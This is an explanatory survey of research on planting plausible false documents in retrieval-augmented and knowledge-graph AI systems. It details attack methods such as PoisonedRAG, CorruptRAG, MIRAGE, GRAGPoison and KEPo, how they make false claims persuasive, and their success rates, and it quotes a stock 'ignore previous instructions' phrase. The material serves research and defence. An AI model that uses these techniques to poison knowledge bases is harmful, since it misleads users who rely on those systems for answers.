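# Plausible false documents in knowledge bases: how they are planted and how well perplexity, fact conflict and graph linkage detect them

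## Retrieval systems, false documents and how detectors are scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a store of documents, called the knowledge base, and a language model uses them to answer a question. The knowledge base may hold Wikipedia articles, a company's internal files, medical papers or web pages. A poisoned document is one that somebody plants there to make the system give a wrong answer. Some poisoned documents are gibberish or contain hidden commands. Others are ordinary, fluent prose that gives a false claim a background and an orderly account of how it came to be true. Researchers have tried to detect such prose by measuring how predictable it is, checking it against established facts, and examining how it connects to the rest of the knowledge base.

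The name RAG comes from Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. *M-RAG* (2026) calls the design a common interface between language models and external data. Language models store facts in their parameters, the numbers set during training. Lewis and Perez wanted a way around this because such facts are hard to update and the source of an answer is hard to trace. With retrieval, an operator can update the system by changing the documents. This also makes poisoning possible, since anyone who can change the documents can change the answers without altering the model.

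### One question through a RAG system

An example question is "Who owned NeoChip before its shares were listed?" NeoChip is an imaginary chipmaker in a sample news item that *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) uses to explain its system. The item reports a strong first week of trading and mentions that Quantum Systems bought NeoChip in 2016.

Before any question arrives, the system splits its documents into passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built a test chatbot on a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia by cutting the articles into pieces of 100 words, which gave about 21 million passages. A neural network, the text encoder, then turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the question comes in, a question encoder does the same to it. The retriever compares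 the two vectors and gives each passage T a score for the question Q:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the two encoders and Sim is a standard measure of closeness between vectors, such as the dot product or cosine similarity. The retriever ranks the passages by this score and keeps the top k. Zou and colleagues use k = 5 by default. The system puts the question and those five passages into a prompt, and the model generates an answer. If the NeoChip item is among the five, the answer should be Quantum Systems.

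The score does not measure whether a passage is true. A passage naming some other firm as NeoChip's former owner would be about as close to the question as the genuine one, and could take one of the five places. In this plain design, the search compares the question with the same text that the model receives as evidence. *M-RAG* proposes a short key for searching and a richer text for answering, but most of the poisoning experiments concern systems that use one text for both.

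### What graph-based retrieval adds

Plain retrieval works when a few passages contain the answer. It does badly on questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are, because no five passages hold the answer. Edge and colleagues, at Microsoft, built GraphRAG to handle these. (Some papers use "GraphRAG" for the whole class of such systems. Here it means Microsoft's, and "graph-based retrieval" means the class.)

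GraphRAG also starts by splitting documents into chunks. A language model then extracts entities from each chunk, such as people, places and organisations, and the relationships between them, with a short description of each entity and relationship. From the news item, it should extract NeoChip, Quantum Systems and a relationship described as Quantum Systems owning NeoChip from 2016 until it became publicly traded. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) gives the usual notation for a relationship, a triple of subject, relation and object, which here is (Quantum Systems, owned, NeoChip). The model can also extract claims, which are factual statements about an entity, such as dates and events.

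The software next merges the extracted entities and relationships into one graph, with entities as nodes and relationships as edges. In the version that Edge and colleagues tested, two mentions count as the same entity if their names match exactly, and an edge gains weight each time the same relationship appears again. A planted document that uses the name NeoChip therefore attaches to the existing NeoChip node, and several planted documents that repeat one claim can make its edge heavier.

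The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, groups of nodes with many connections among themselves, and divides those into smaller communities until no further split is possible. A language model summarizes each community. If a community's material exceeds the model's input limit, the descriptions of its best-connected entities go in first.

Microsoft's *Query Engine*, part of the software's documentation, describes two main ways to search the result:

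- **Local search** suits questions about particular entities, like the one about NeoChip. The system finds entities related in meaning to the question and uses them, in the words of Microsoft's *local search* page, as "access points into the knowledge graph", from which it collects neighbouring entities and relationships.
- **Global search** suits questions about the whole collection. The system shuffles the community summaries and divides them into batches, and the model writes a partial answer from each batch with a helpfulness score from 0 to 100. The system drops the zeros, and the model combines the best of the rest into a final answer.

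*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) keeps the extraction step but drops the search through communities. A language model draws specific and thematic keywords from the question. The system matches the specific keywords to entities and the thematic ones to relationships, then adds their immediate neighbours in the graph. LightRAG processes each new document alone and joins the result to the existing graph, so a planted document would enter through the same routine update as any other.

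In local search, a poisoned document can influence the answer both through a relationship in the graph and through its own wording. Microsoft's documentation describes local search as combining graph data with chunks of the original documents, and *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists text chunks among the material that reaches the model. According to *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), building the graph first prevents injected text from going directly to the model that answers. That description fits global search, where the model works from summaries, better than it fits local search.

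### What counts as a plausible false document

One question in PoisonedRAG is who the chief executive of OpenAI is, and the attacker wants the answer to be Tim Cook, who was then running Apple. Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a text supporting this answer, and it produced a few smooth sentences about a surprising leadership change in 2024, in which Cook left Apple to bring his experience to OpenAI. The grammar is fine, the people and companies are real, and the event has a date and a reason, so only the central claim is false.

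A plausible false document is a poisoned document written in fluent, coherent prose, without garbled text or hidden commands. It is easy to confuse with three other things.

*Garbled optimised text* comes from an algorithm that changes words or characters until the retriever scores the text highly. An earlier attack that Zou and colleagues use for comparison produces strings of random characters that the retriever ranks near the top for many questions. These strings contain no claim, so they can hardly lead the model to a particular wrong answer.

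*Hidden instructions*, also known as prompt injection, give the model a command, such as to output a certain answer whenever it receives a certain question, and depend on the model obeying it. A false document instead depends on the model accepting a statement as evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that commands work poorly in graph-based retrieval, because a sentence like "ignore previous instructions" contains no entities or relationships to extract.

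*Honest error* may differ from a planted falsehood only in its origin. A page whose author misremembered NeoChip's former owner could match a planted page word for word, and a detector that works on the text could not tell them apart. This affects how experiments score detectors, because researchers normally label as poisoned only the documents they planted. If a detector flags a mistake that was already in the collection, the experiment counts a false alarm, even though an operator might want to know about it.

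Not all published attacks fully fit the definition. In the basic version of PoisonedRAG, each poisoned text opens with the exact target question and continues with the false passage. The text is readable, but few genuine documents begin that way. Another version replaces the question with words that an algorithm has chosen to make the text more likely to be retrieved, which may leave half the text garbled and half fluent. A detector that catches these texts may be reacting to the opening, and it would then work less well on an article that contains only a false story.

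### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker, is that the attacker can add text to the collection but cannot change the retriever or the language model. Zou and colleagues say an attacker could add text by editing Wikipedia, by publishing fake news or malicious websites where a web crawler will collect them, or by working inside the organisation that owns the knowledge base. The attacker chooses the target questions beforehand and may use a language model to write the documents.

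Studies differ in what they let the attacker see.

| Study | Existing documents | Retriever | Answers from the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues | No access | No access in one setting, full knowledge of its parameters in another | No access |
| Liang and colleagues | No access, and no view of the graph | No access | Not part of the stated model |
| Chen and colleagues | No access | No access | The attacker can ask questions and see the replies |

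An attacker can plausibly have full knowledge of the retriever, since many systems use one that anybody can download. Seeing the system's replies also helps the attacker. Chen and colleagues, for example, first ask the system the target question, then build their false story from its correct answer.

All three studies put the poisoned text into the collection themselves, so their success rates do not account for how often Wikipedia's editors, a crawler's filters or a company's reviewers would have stopped it. Their threat models also state what the attacker knows about the documents, the retriever and the model, but not about any detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and writes to avoid it, is a harder test for a detector.

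### What detectors measure, and the definition of perplexity

Perplexity detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a document is, and flag text that is unusually hard to predict. Fact-conflict detectors compare a document's claims with facts the defender already trusts, or with what the model can answer without retrieval, and flag contradictions. Linkage detectors examine how documents and claims connect to or resemble one another, and flag patterns such as an isolated claim or a cluster of near-identical texts.

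Perplexity needs an exact definition. A language model works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives p(Y), the probability of the whole text Y. If Y has n tokens, its perplexity is

PPL(Y) = p(Y)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. Raising that to the power −1/4 gives the fourth root of 256, so the perplexity is 4. The text is as surprising, on average, as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. If every token had probability 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. The root makes texts of different lengths comparable; without it, every long document would look improbable. Chen and colleagues use a related quantity, conditional perplexity, which measures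 how surprising a text is when it follows another text, such as an established fact.

Calculating perplexity requires a language model's probabilities, and different models give the same text different values, so a perplexity figure means little without knowing which model produced it. Zou and colleagues say they used "cl100k_base" from OpenAI's tiktoken library. That is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but assigns no probabilities, so the name does not identify the model behind their scores.

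Perplexity also measures predictability, not truth. If the year in which Quantum Systems bought NeoChip is changed from 2016 to 2017, a model that has never encountered either firm will probably assign both versions similar perplexity. A true passage full of part numbers or rare chemical names may have very high perplexity. The argument for using perplexity as a detector is that text garbled by an algorithm should look unnatural. Whether it also detects prose that a language model wrote to sound natural has to be tested by experiment.

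### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer. If an attacker targets 100 questions and the system gives the chosen answer to 60, the ASR is 60%. Studies count successes differently, which can change the ASR considerably.

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the system's reply. If that answer were Tim Cook, the reply "OpenAI's chief executive is Sam Altman, not Tim Cook" would count as a success. They also judged replies by hand for one set of questions and five language models, and the two success rates never differed by more than 8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues instead have GPT-4o judge whether the reply supports the attacker's answer.

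Liang and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which seek one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong answer. Scoring untargeted attacks requires care because systems also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Clean accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly when nothing has been poisoned, was 70%, 80% and 83% on three standard question sets in PoisonedRAG's default setting. Under the untargeted rule, a system with 70% clean accuracy has an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% before any attack, unless the experimenter first removes the questions it already gets wrong. For roughly this reason, Chen and colleagues also report a conditional ASR, which covers only questions the system had answered correctly.

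Clean accuracy matters for detectors too. A detector that discards half the knowledge base may well remove the poisoned documents, but the system will also lose many correct answers.

A detector usually gives each document a suspicion score, and the operator picks a threshold and flags every document that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned documents flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean documents flagged. Suppose four poisoned documents score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four clean ones score 8, 5, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags three of the four poisoned documents and one of the four clean ones, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches every poisoned document but raises the false positive rate to 50%.

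The AUC, or "area under the curve", sums up performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 16 pairs of one poisoned and one clean document. The poisoned document that scored 9 is above all four clean ones, those that scored 7 and 6 are each above three, and the one that scored 3 is above two. The poisoned document therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.2 would mean that the detector usually scores clean documents above poisoned ones.

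An operator cannot predict the number of false alarms from the AUC alone, because that number also depends on the threshold and on how rare poisoned documents are in the collection.

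## Experiments on planting false documents in text collections

For a planted document to change an answer, the retriever has to place it among the top k passages for the question, and the language model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Both follow from what the attacker is trying to maximise. Say the attacker has M target questions, wants the wrong answer R_i to each question Q_i, and adds a set of poisoned texts Γ to the knowledge base D. The attacker then looks for the Γ that gives the largest value of

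(1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]

Here E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ) is the set of passages the retriever returns from the poisoned knowledge base, and 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the ASR. A planted text can raise the ASR only if the retriever returns it and it changes the model's answer.

A planted text must rank high enough to be retrieved and must support the attacker's answer, and it can easily meet one condition but not the other. A copy of the question, for example, is about the easiest text to retrieve but makes no claim. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions (NQ), a standard question set that comes with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They planted five texts for each question and let the system retrieve five passages. Copies of the question filled all five places but succeeded in producing the attacker's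 answer only 3% of the time. False passages without the question filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. False passages that opened with the question filled 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

The 69% figure is more useful here because a false passage without a copied question in front is closer to a plausible false document. Such passages succeeded 57% of the time on MS-MARCO, a question set that draws on web pages, and every time on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts. So the copied question helps a lot on some collections and is unnecessary on others.

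### PoisonedRAG and its five passages per question

PoisonedRAG meets the two conditions with two separate pieces of text. For the generation condition, GPT-4 writes a false passage of about 30 words, and the attacker gives a language model the question with that passage as its only source. If the model does not produce the wrong answer, GPT-4 writes another passage, up to a limit of 50 attempts. The average was under three attempts on every question set. For the retrieval condition, the attacker puts either the question itself or words chosen by an algorithm before the passage.

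Zou and colleagues tested this attack in 2024 on eight language models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. They used 100 questions from each of the three question sets. When the attacker could not see the retriever, the attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

They then tested the same questions on the chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages. The attack success rate was 95% for the NQ questions, 100% for HotpotQA and 94% for MS-MARCO. A larger collection protects the system only if it adds passages closer to the question than the planted ones.

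The attack also barely affects questions the attacker did not target. Across 1,000 such questions, the system retrieved poisoned passages for 0.3%, and these changed none of the answers. An operator who monitored overall accuracy would probably see nothing wrong.

More elaborate systems resisted the attack somewhat better. Self-RAG trains the model to decide when to use retrieved text and to criticise its own output, and CRAG adds a component that assesses the relevance of retrieved passages. When the planted passages opened with the question, PoisonedRAG succeeded between 73% and 87% of the time against these two systems. Checking relevance does not help much against a passage that is relevant but false. Against an agent that searched in several steps, the attack succeeded between 52% and 72% of the time.

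The attack also worked on fact-checking. In the FEVER dataset, the system must decide whether the retrieved texts support a claim, refute it or leave it undecided. The attacker picked a wrong verdict for each of 100 claims, and the system gave that verdict 97% of the time.

### Why five out of five tests obedience more than belief

These figures are mostly evidence that language models follow instructions, not that they are gullible. In the default setting, the attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves five, so the model usually sees only poisoned text. The system's instructions tell it to answer from the supplied passages, and to say it does not know if the answer is not there. A model that follows those instructions will give the attacker's answer even if its built-in knowledge contains the right one.

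A fairer test of belief puts true and false passages side by side. Zou and colleagues did this in an appendix, by fixing how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. These are the success rates for passages that open with the question:

| Poisoned passages among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
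| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one of five retrieved passages is false, the system still gives the false answer about half the time. The other four passages need not contain the correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five passages for 50 NQ questions in a clean system. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. A single false passage therefore often appears alongside only one or two relevant genuine passages, and sometimes none.

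Retrieving more text weakens the attack. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages on HotpotQA from 5 to 50, the five poisoned passages made up about a tenth of what the model read, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99% to 41%. The extra passages may have included more support for the true answer, or the false ones may have been harder to pick out in a longer prompt. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. The ASR rose again when the attacker planted more passages, and the longer prompts cost the operator more to process.

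In one failed attack, the attacker wanted the model to give the wrong name for the acetate ion. GPT-4 wrote a false passage set in an imaginary universe but also mentioned the ion's usual name, and GPT-3.5 answered with that name. Zou and colleagues note that attacks can fail this way even when every retrieved passage is poisoned. They attribute these failures to false passages that include the correct answer, which better-written ones would leave out.

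### Attacks with a single document

If one ordinary false passage succeeds about half the time, an attacker who can plant only one needs a more effective passage. Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG for this case. The attack also requires the correct answer, which they note an attacker can usually get by asking the system beforehand.

CorruptRAG's planted text opens with the question, as PoisonedRAG's does, to get it retrieved. PoisonedRAG's passage then states the false claim and leaves the model to weigh it against the other retrieved passages. CorruptRAG's text also mentions the true answer, but describes it as outdated and presents the false one as current, so any genuine passage that gives the true answer appears outdated. In one version of the attack, the text is little more than these assertions strung together. In another, a language model rewrites them as a coherent passage,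 which is meant to affect related questions as well as the one the attacker chose.

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on the same three question sets, planting one text per question and retrieving five passages. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack, one text per question | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, opening with the question | 52% | 83% |
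| A direct command to give the wrong answer | 64% | 95% |
| CorruptRAG, both versions | 84% | 98% |

All three kinds of text contain the question, and the retriever found nearly all of them, so most of the gap between them arises after retrieval. Plain false statements did worse than commands here. They did better in PoisonedRAG's own experiments with five texts, partly because the retriever found fewer of the commands.

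CorruptRAG was also less affected than PoisonedRAG by the retrieval of more text, because its planted text already explains away the genuine evidence. Its ASR stayed roughly level as the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30. Under a stronger version of the defence that retrieves more text, the ASR of a single PoisonedRAG passage fell from 69% to 14% on NQ, while the ASRs of the two CorruptRAG versions fell from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

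Zhang and colleagues argue that CorruptRAG's texts are not disguised commands. When they told the model to disregard instructions in retrieved text, the attack success rate of a direct command fell from 78% to 63% on Natural Questions, while CorruptRAG's barely changed. This is reasonable evidence, but the version of CorruptRAG made of bare assertions is more about other sources than about the subject, and few genuine documents read that way. The rewritten version is closer to ordinary prose, apart from the question at the start.

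Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, also limit the attacker to one document but target multi-hop questions, which are harder because they require connecting several facts. To answer "Who ran the company that bought NeoChip?", for example, the system has to find the buyer and then its chief. A document that gives a wrong final answer without the intermediate link may not be retrieved, or may not change the model's answer. The attack, AuthChain, supplies a chain of evidence that connects the parts of the question, along with signs of authority that make the model more likely to rely on the document than on other documents or its built-in knowledge. They tested it on six language models and report significantly higher success rates than earlier attacks.

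### MIRAGE: writing without knowing the question

All of these attackers know the question in advance. In practice, users phrase questions in their own way, and an attacker usually cannot see what they type. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who does not know the question in advance, cannot see any part of the target system, and plants one document. (KEPo, the attack on graph-based retrieval, is a different paper whose first author is also named Chen.)

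The attack starts from a genuine document, such as a medical abstract or a financial report, and works in three stages.

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the document. It then invents questions that six kinds of reader might ask about them, from a novice who wants definitions to an analyst who wants exact figures. It also rewrites the document with one or more facts changed.
2. The model works a selection of those questions into the prose, as subordinate clauses and asides. This moves the document's embedding towards the questions that people are likely to ask, without a copied question at the top.
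3. The attacker scores the draft with stand-in models. A stand-in retriever measures how close the draft is to the invented questions. A stand-in language model reads the draft next to the genuine document and answers a question, and a judge checks which of the two it followed. A language model then explains why the best draft so far beats the worst and writes new drafts, for up to 20 rounds.

PoisonedRAG accepts a passage if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when that passage is its only context. MIRAGE repeatedly revises a false document until it outperforms the true version.

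Chen and colleagues tested MIRAGE on three collections of longer documents: BioASQ (biomedical literature), FinQA (financial reports) and TiEBe (news events). Average document length ranges from about 1,500 characters in BioASQ to 8,300 in TiEBe, compared with fewer than 500 in the older question sets. They ran 1,000 trials on each collection, each time asking a question they had not used in the attack, and had GPT-5 mini judge the replies.

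Their ASR appears to cover only trials in which the poisoned document was among the top five. They leave it undefined for attacks whose documents the retriever never returned, and the percentages match whole numbers of retrieved cases, such as 593 out of 757 on BioASQ. The last column below multiplies this ASR by the retrieval rate, which gives a figure closer to the ASR in the other studies. The answering model is GPT-4o mini. The PoisonedRAG rows show a one-document version that uses the invented questions.

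| Collection | Attack | Retrieved | False answer once retrieved | False answer overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ | MIRAGE | 76% | 78% | 59% |
| BioASQ | PoisonedRAG | 70% | 56% | 39% |
| FinQA | MIRAGE | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| FinQA | PoisonedRAG | 93% | 89% | 83% |
| TiEBe | MIRAGE | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| TiEBe | PoisonedRAG | 100% | 54% | 54% |

MIRAGE does better on all three collections, but the near-perfect retrieval on FinQA and TiEBe was from small knowledge bases, with about 2,100 and 3,100 documents. On BioASQ, which has about 40,000, the retriever missed the poisoned document in a quarter of the trials. All three are far smaller than PoisonedRAG's collection of 21 million passages, so it is hard to say how often a retriever would return a document written for unknown questions from a collection of that size.

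In the trials above, the attacker does not know the user's wording but does know which fact the question will be about. Chen and colleagues ran a harder version in which the attacker alters facts throughout a document and the question may concern any of them. The retriever returned the poisoned document in 40%, 41% and 90% of trials on the three collections, and the model was misled in 47%, 43% and 18% of those cases. This works out to an overall success rate of 16% to 19%, much lower than when the attacker knows which fact to target.

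Retrieving more passages did not reduce the attack's overall success rate on BioASQ. As the number of passages rose from 5 to 20, the success rate in trials where the retriever found the poisoned document fell from 78% to 63%, which Chen and colleagues describe as dilution by genuine evidence. But the retriever also found the poisoned document more often, in 95% of trials rather than 76%, so the overall rate stayed at about 59% or 60%.

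### Which models the figures cover

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for their main results and also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. These are the newest models used for any success rate reported here, and none dates from 2026. The PoisonedRAG figures come from models several generations old. The experiments therefore don't show how often a 2026 frontier model would accept the same documents.

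The evidence that stronger models resist planted documents better is mixed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o had the lowest attack success rate in five of the six comparisons involving CorruptRAG, though it still gave the attacker's answer at least 84% of the time. Against the single PoisonedRAG passage, the much older GPT-3.5-turbo resisted about as well as GPT-4o on NQ and slightly better on the other two datasets. A stronger model may have more built-in knowledge to set against a false passage, but it may also be better at following an instruction to rely on retrieved text.

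### What makes a document persuasive to a model

Agreement among documents matters, as the rising figures for one to five poisoned passages show. Relevance also seems to matter beyond its effect on retrieval. Zou and colleagues tested different poisoned passages while keeping the number at one in five. Those that opened with the plain question beat those with words chosen by an algorithm on all three question sets, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Zou and colleagues suspect that the question itself makes the model more likely to follow the passage. The algorithm's garbled wording may also make the model less likely to do so.

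Chen and colleagues also ran trials in which the model had to name the one document it was relying on. On TiEBe, it named the adapted PoisonedRAG document in 77% of the cases where the retriever had found it, and MIRAGE's in 74%. Yet in the ordinary trials MIRAGE produced the false answer far more often, 75% against 54%. This suggests that a false document the model would name as its source does not always lead it to give the false answer. TiEBe alone would be weak evidence for this, but the BioASQ experiments point the same way.

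On BioASQ, Chen and colleagues added the parts of MIRAGE one at a time. A simple false rewrite of the genuine document misled the model in 51% of the cases where the retriever found it. Listing the claims and working questions into the prose raised the retrieval rate from 47% to 66% but barely changed how often retrieved documents misled the model. Rewarding drafts for closeness to the invented questions, and using the six kinds of reader to invent them, raised that share to 61%. Rewarding drafts for beating the genuine document then raised it to 78%, while the retrieval rate fell from 80% to 76%. An attacker can therefore optimise persuasiveness separately from retrieval, with only a small drop in retrieval.

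It is less certain what the optimisation adds to the text. The instructions for comparing drafts direct the model's attention to citations and named institutions, precise statistics, recent dates, claims of wide agreement, and passages that dismiss contrary evidence in advance. Chen and colleagues did not remove these features one by one, so their results cannot show which of them matter. CorruptRAG gives firmer evidence that the last feature matters, since a text that dismisses the true answer did much better than one that only states the false answer. Zhang and colleagues also deleted key words from the dismissive text, such as "outdated" and "latest", one at a time, and the attack still worked, so the effect does not depend on any single word.

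Whatever makes these documents misleading carries over between models. Documents that Chen and colleagues tuned against gpt-oss-120b misled Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86% of the cases where the retriever found them. A system prompt telling GPT-4o mini to check retrieved text for logical inconsistencies and ignore embedded commands lowered MIRAGE's success rate on BioASQ only from 78% to 73%. A well-made false document may contain no inconsistencies, so the model has to notice that the document disagrees with the others and decide which to trust.

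## Experiments on planting false documents in systems that build a knowledge graph

In a system that builds a knowledge graph, the false claim in a planted document must also survive the extraction of entities and relationships, and then compete with everything else in the graph about the same entities.

Liang and colleagues measured how much this matters by aiming PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues designed for plain text collections, at plain RAG, GraphRAG and LightRAG. They used four sets of about 300 questions, all of which require joining several facts. One set draws on MuSiQue, a public collection of general-knowledge questions, and the others cover geography, medicine and cyber-security. For each question they planted five false statements of up to 30 tokens. These are the attack success rates:

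| Question set | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Building a graph lowered the attack's success rate on every dataset, by 31 points on MuSiQue under GraphRAG and by as much as 34 points on the cyber-security dataset under LightRAG, but the attack still worked more than half the time. Liang and colleagues scored these as untargeted attacks, so the figures may include mistakes the systems would have made anyway.

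Chen and colleagues, who designed the KEPo attack, count an attack as successful only if the reply supports the attacker's answer. They found a similar drop on MuSiQue, where PoisonedRAG succeeded 84.2% of the time under plain RAG and 53.6% in GraphRAG's local search. On questions about cancer guidelines, the success rate dropped much more, from 72.2% to 15.2%. GraphRAG therefore seems to protect against PoisonedRAG, but how much depends heavily on the document collection.

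### Why a bare false statement gets lost

Liang and colleagues explain the fall using the example of a question about how to mitigate Stuxnet, a piece of malware. The genuine answer takes two steps through the graph. Stuxnet uses a technique called DLL Injection, and a safeguard called Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates that technique. PoisonedRAG's text leaves out DLL Injection and names network intrusion prevention and user training as ways to mitigate Stuxnet.

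In plain RAG, that sentence is close enough to the question for the retriever to find it, and the model receives it unchanged. In GraphRAG, the extraction model may leave the claim out. When its input contains both genuine and false text, it also tends to write a description that follows the genuine text.

Even if a false claim gets into the graph, the search may not retrieve it. The search ranks relationships partly by the degree of the entities they join, which is the number of relationships each entity already has. DLL Injection probably has many, while User Training has few because the attacker has only just introduced it. The false relationship will therefore usually rank below the genuine one and may never reach the model.

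This account is reasonable, but the experiment compares whole systems, so it does not show how much of the fall comes from extraction and how much from ranking.

### GRAGPoison: changing a relationship that many questions share

Liang and colleagues then built GRAGPoison, an attack that gives the false claim better connections. It changes a relationship in the middle of the chain instead of the final answer, and it works in three steps.

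*Choosing the relationship.* How to mitigate Stuxnet and how to detect it both depend on the technique Stuxnet uses. The attacker cannot see the graph, so a language model reasons through each question and infers which relationships the answer depends on. The attacker picks the relationship shared by the most questions, then the one shared by the most remaining questions, and continues until the chosen relationships cover every question.

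*Adding a competitor.* The attacker replaces the technique DLL Injection with Process Hollowing, which gives the false relationship (Stuxnet, uses, Process Hollowing). On its own, this would contradict the genuine relationship, so the attacker writes in the planted text that Stuxnet switched techniques after a date in 2024 because of an update. A specialist might well find that odd, since Stuxnet came to light in 2010.

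Further texts add neighbours by connecting new entities to both Stuxnet and Process Hollowing. One is Process Creation, which the text presents as a way to detect Process Hollowing. These neighbours raise the degree of Process Hollowing and form a dense cluster around it, so the search is more likely to pick up both the false relationship and the summary of its community.

By default, the attacker writes three versions of each false relationship and adds five neighbours. This is coordinated poisoning, which means planting several differently worded documents that support the same false claim.

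With GPT-4o writing the texts, GRAGPoison succeeded against GraphRAG 89.2% of the time on MuSiQue, 76.1% on geography, 75.8% on medicine and 96.4% on cyber-security. The paper's headline figure of 98% is for an attacker who can see the graph. When only one particular wrong answer counted as success, the rates ranged from 73.8% to 95.0%, so GraphRAG's ordinary mistakes cannot explain most of the effect.

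Each false relationship affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, and the attack needed 16% to 32% fewer tokens per question than PoisonedRAG. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would reduce token use less if the target questions had little in common, and they used labels that mark shared relationships when building their MuSiQue set.

Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time, in the easier setting where the attacker can see the graph. Adding three neighbours to a false relationship that had none raised the success rate by 40 to 60 points, which supports their view that connections matter a great deal. Leaving out the date lowered the success rate by 18.3 points on average, leaving out the explanation for the change by 11.6, and leaving out the explicit denial of the old fact by 7.0. They think a date after the end of the model's training makes the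 model less likely to rely on its built-in knowledge.

A bigger collection gave little protection. The success rate was 92.5% with a graph built from a quarter of the MuSiQue text and 89.2% with one built from all of it.

### KEPo: making the false claim the latest development

GRAGPoison spreads its false claim over many short statements. KEPo, short for Knowledge Evolution Poison, puts the claim at the end of a single dated story. The attacker takes the system's own correct answer and has a language model estimate when it became established. The model then writes a text with five parts, in order of time:

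1. an earlier state of knowledge, which names entities related to the question;
2. the developments that led from there to the accepted fact;
3. the accepted fact;
4. later developments that make the accepted fact look incomplete or out of date;
5. the false claim, with a more recent date and an authoritative source.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the genuine guidelines for diagnosing rectal cancer list MRI, colonoscopy and several other tests, but the attacker wants the answer to be PET scans and genetic profiling. The planted text opens with imaging research in the early 2000s and says that MRI and colonoscopy have been standard. It then mentions recent studies that found limits in them, and ends with a "2024 International Oncology Report" that favors PET scans and genetic profiling.

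The graph already contains rectal cancer, MRI and colonoscopy, and the true part of the story connects the false part to them. The dates give the answering model a basis for choosing the false claim. Chen and colleagues also argue formally that such a story makes the false claim more predictable.

The experiments compared KEPo with three earlier attacks, using questions from MuSiQue and two newer sets. Graph-Story covers little-known fiction from before the twentieth century, and Graph-Medical covers cancer guidelines. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three sets. HippoRAG 2, a graph-based system inspired by human memory, does not distinguish local from global search.

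| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo, single-target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

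All four attacks do about equally well against plain RAG and differ noticeably only when the system builds a graph. KEPo has the highest average against every graph-based system, but even KEPo does worse against these systems than against plain RAG.

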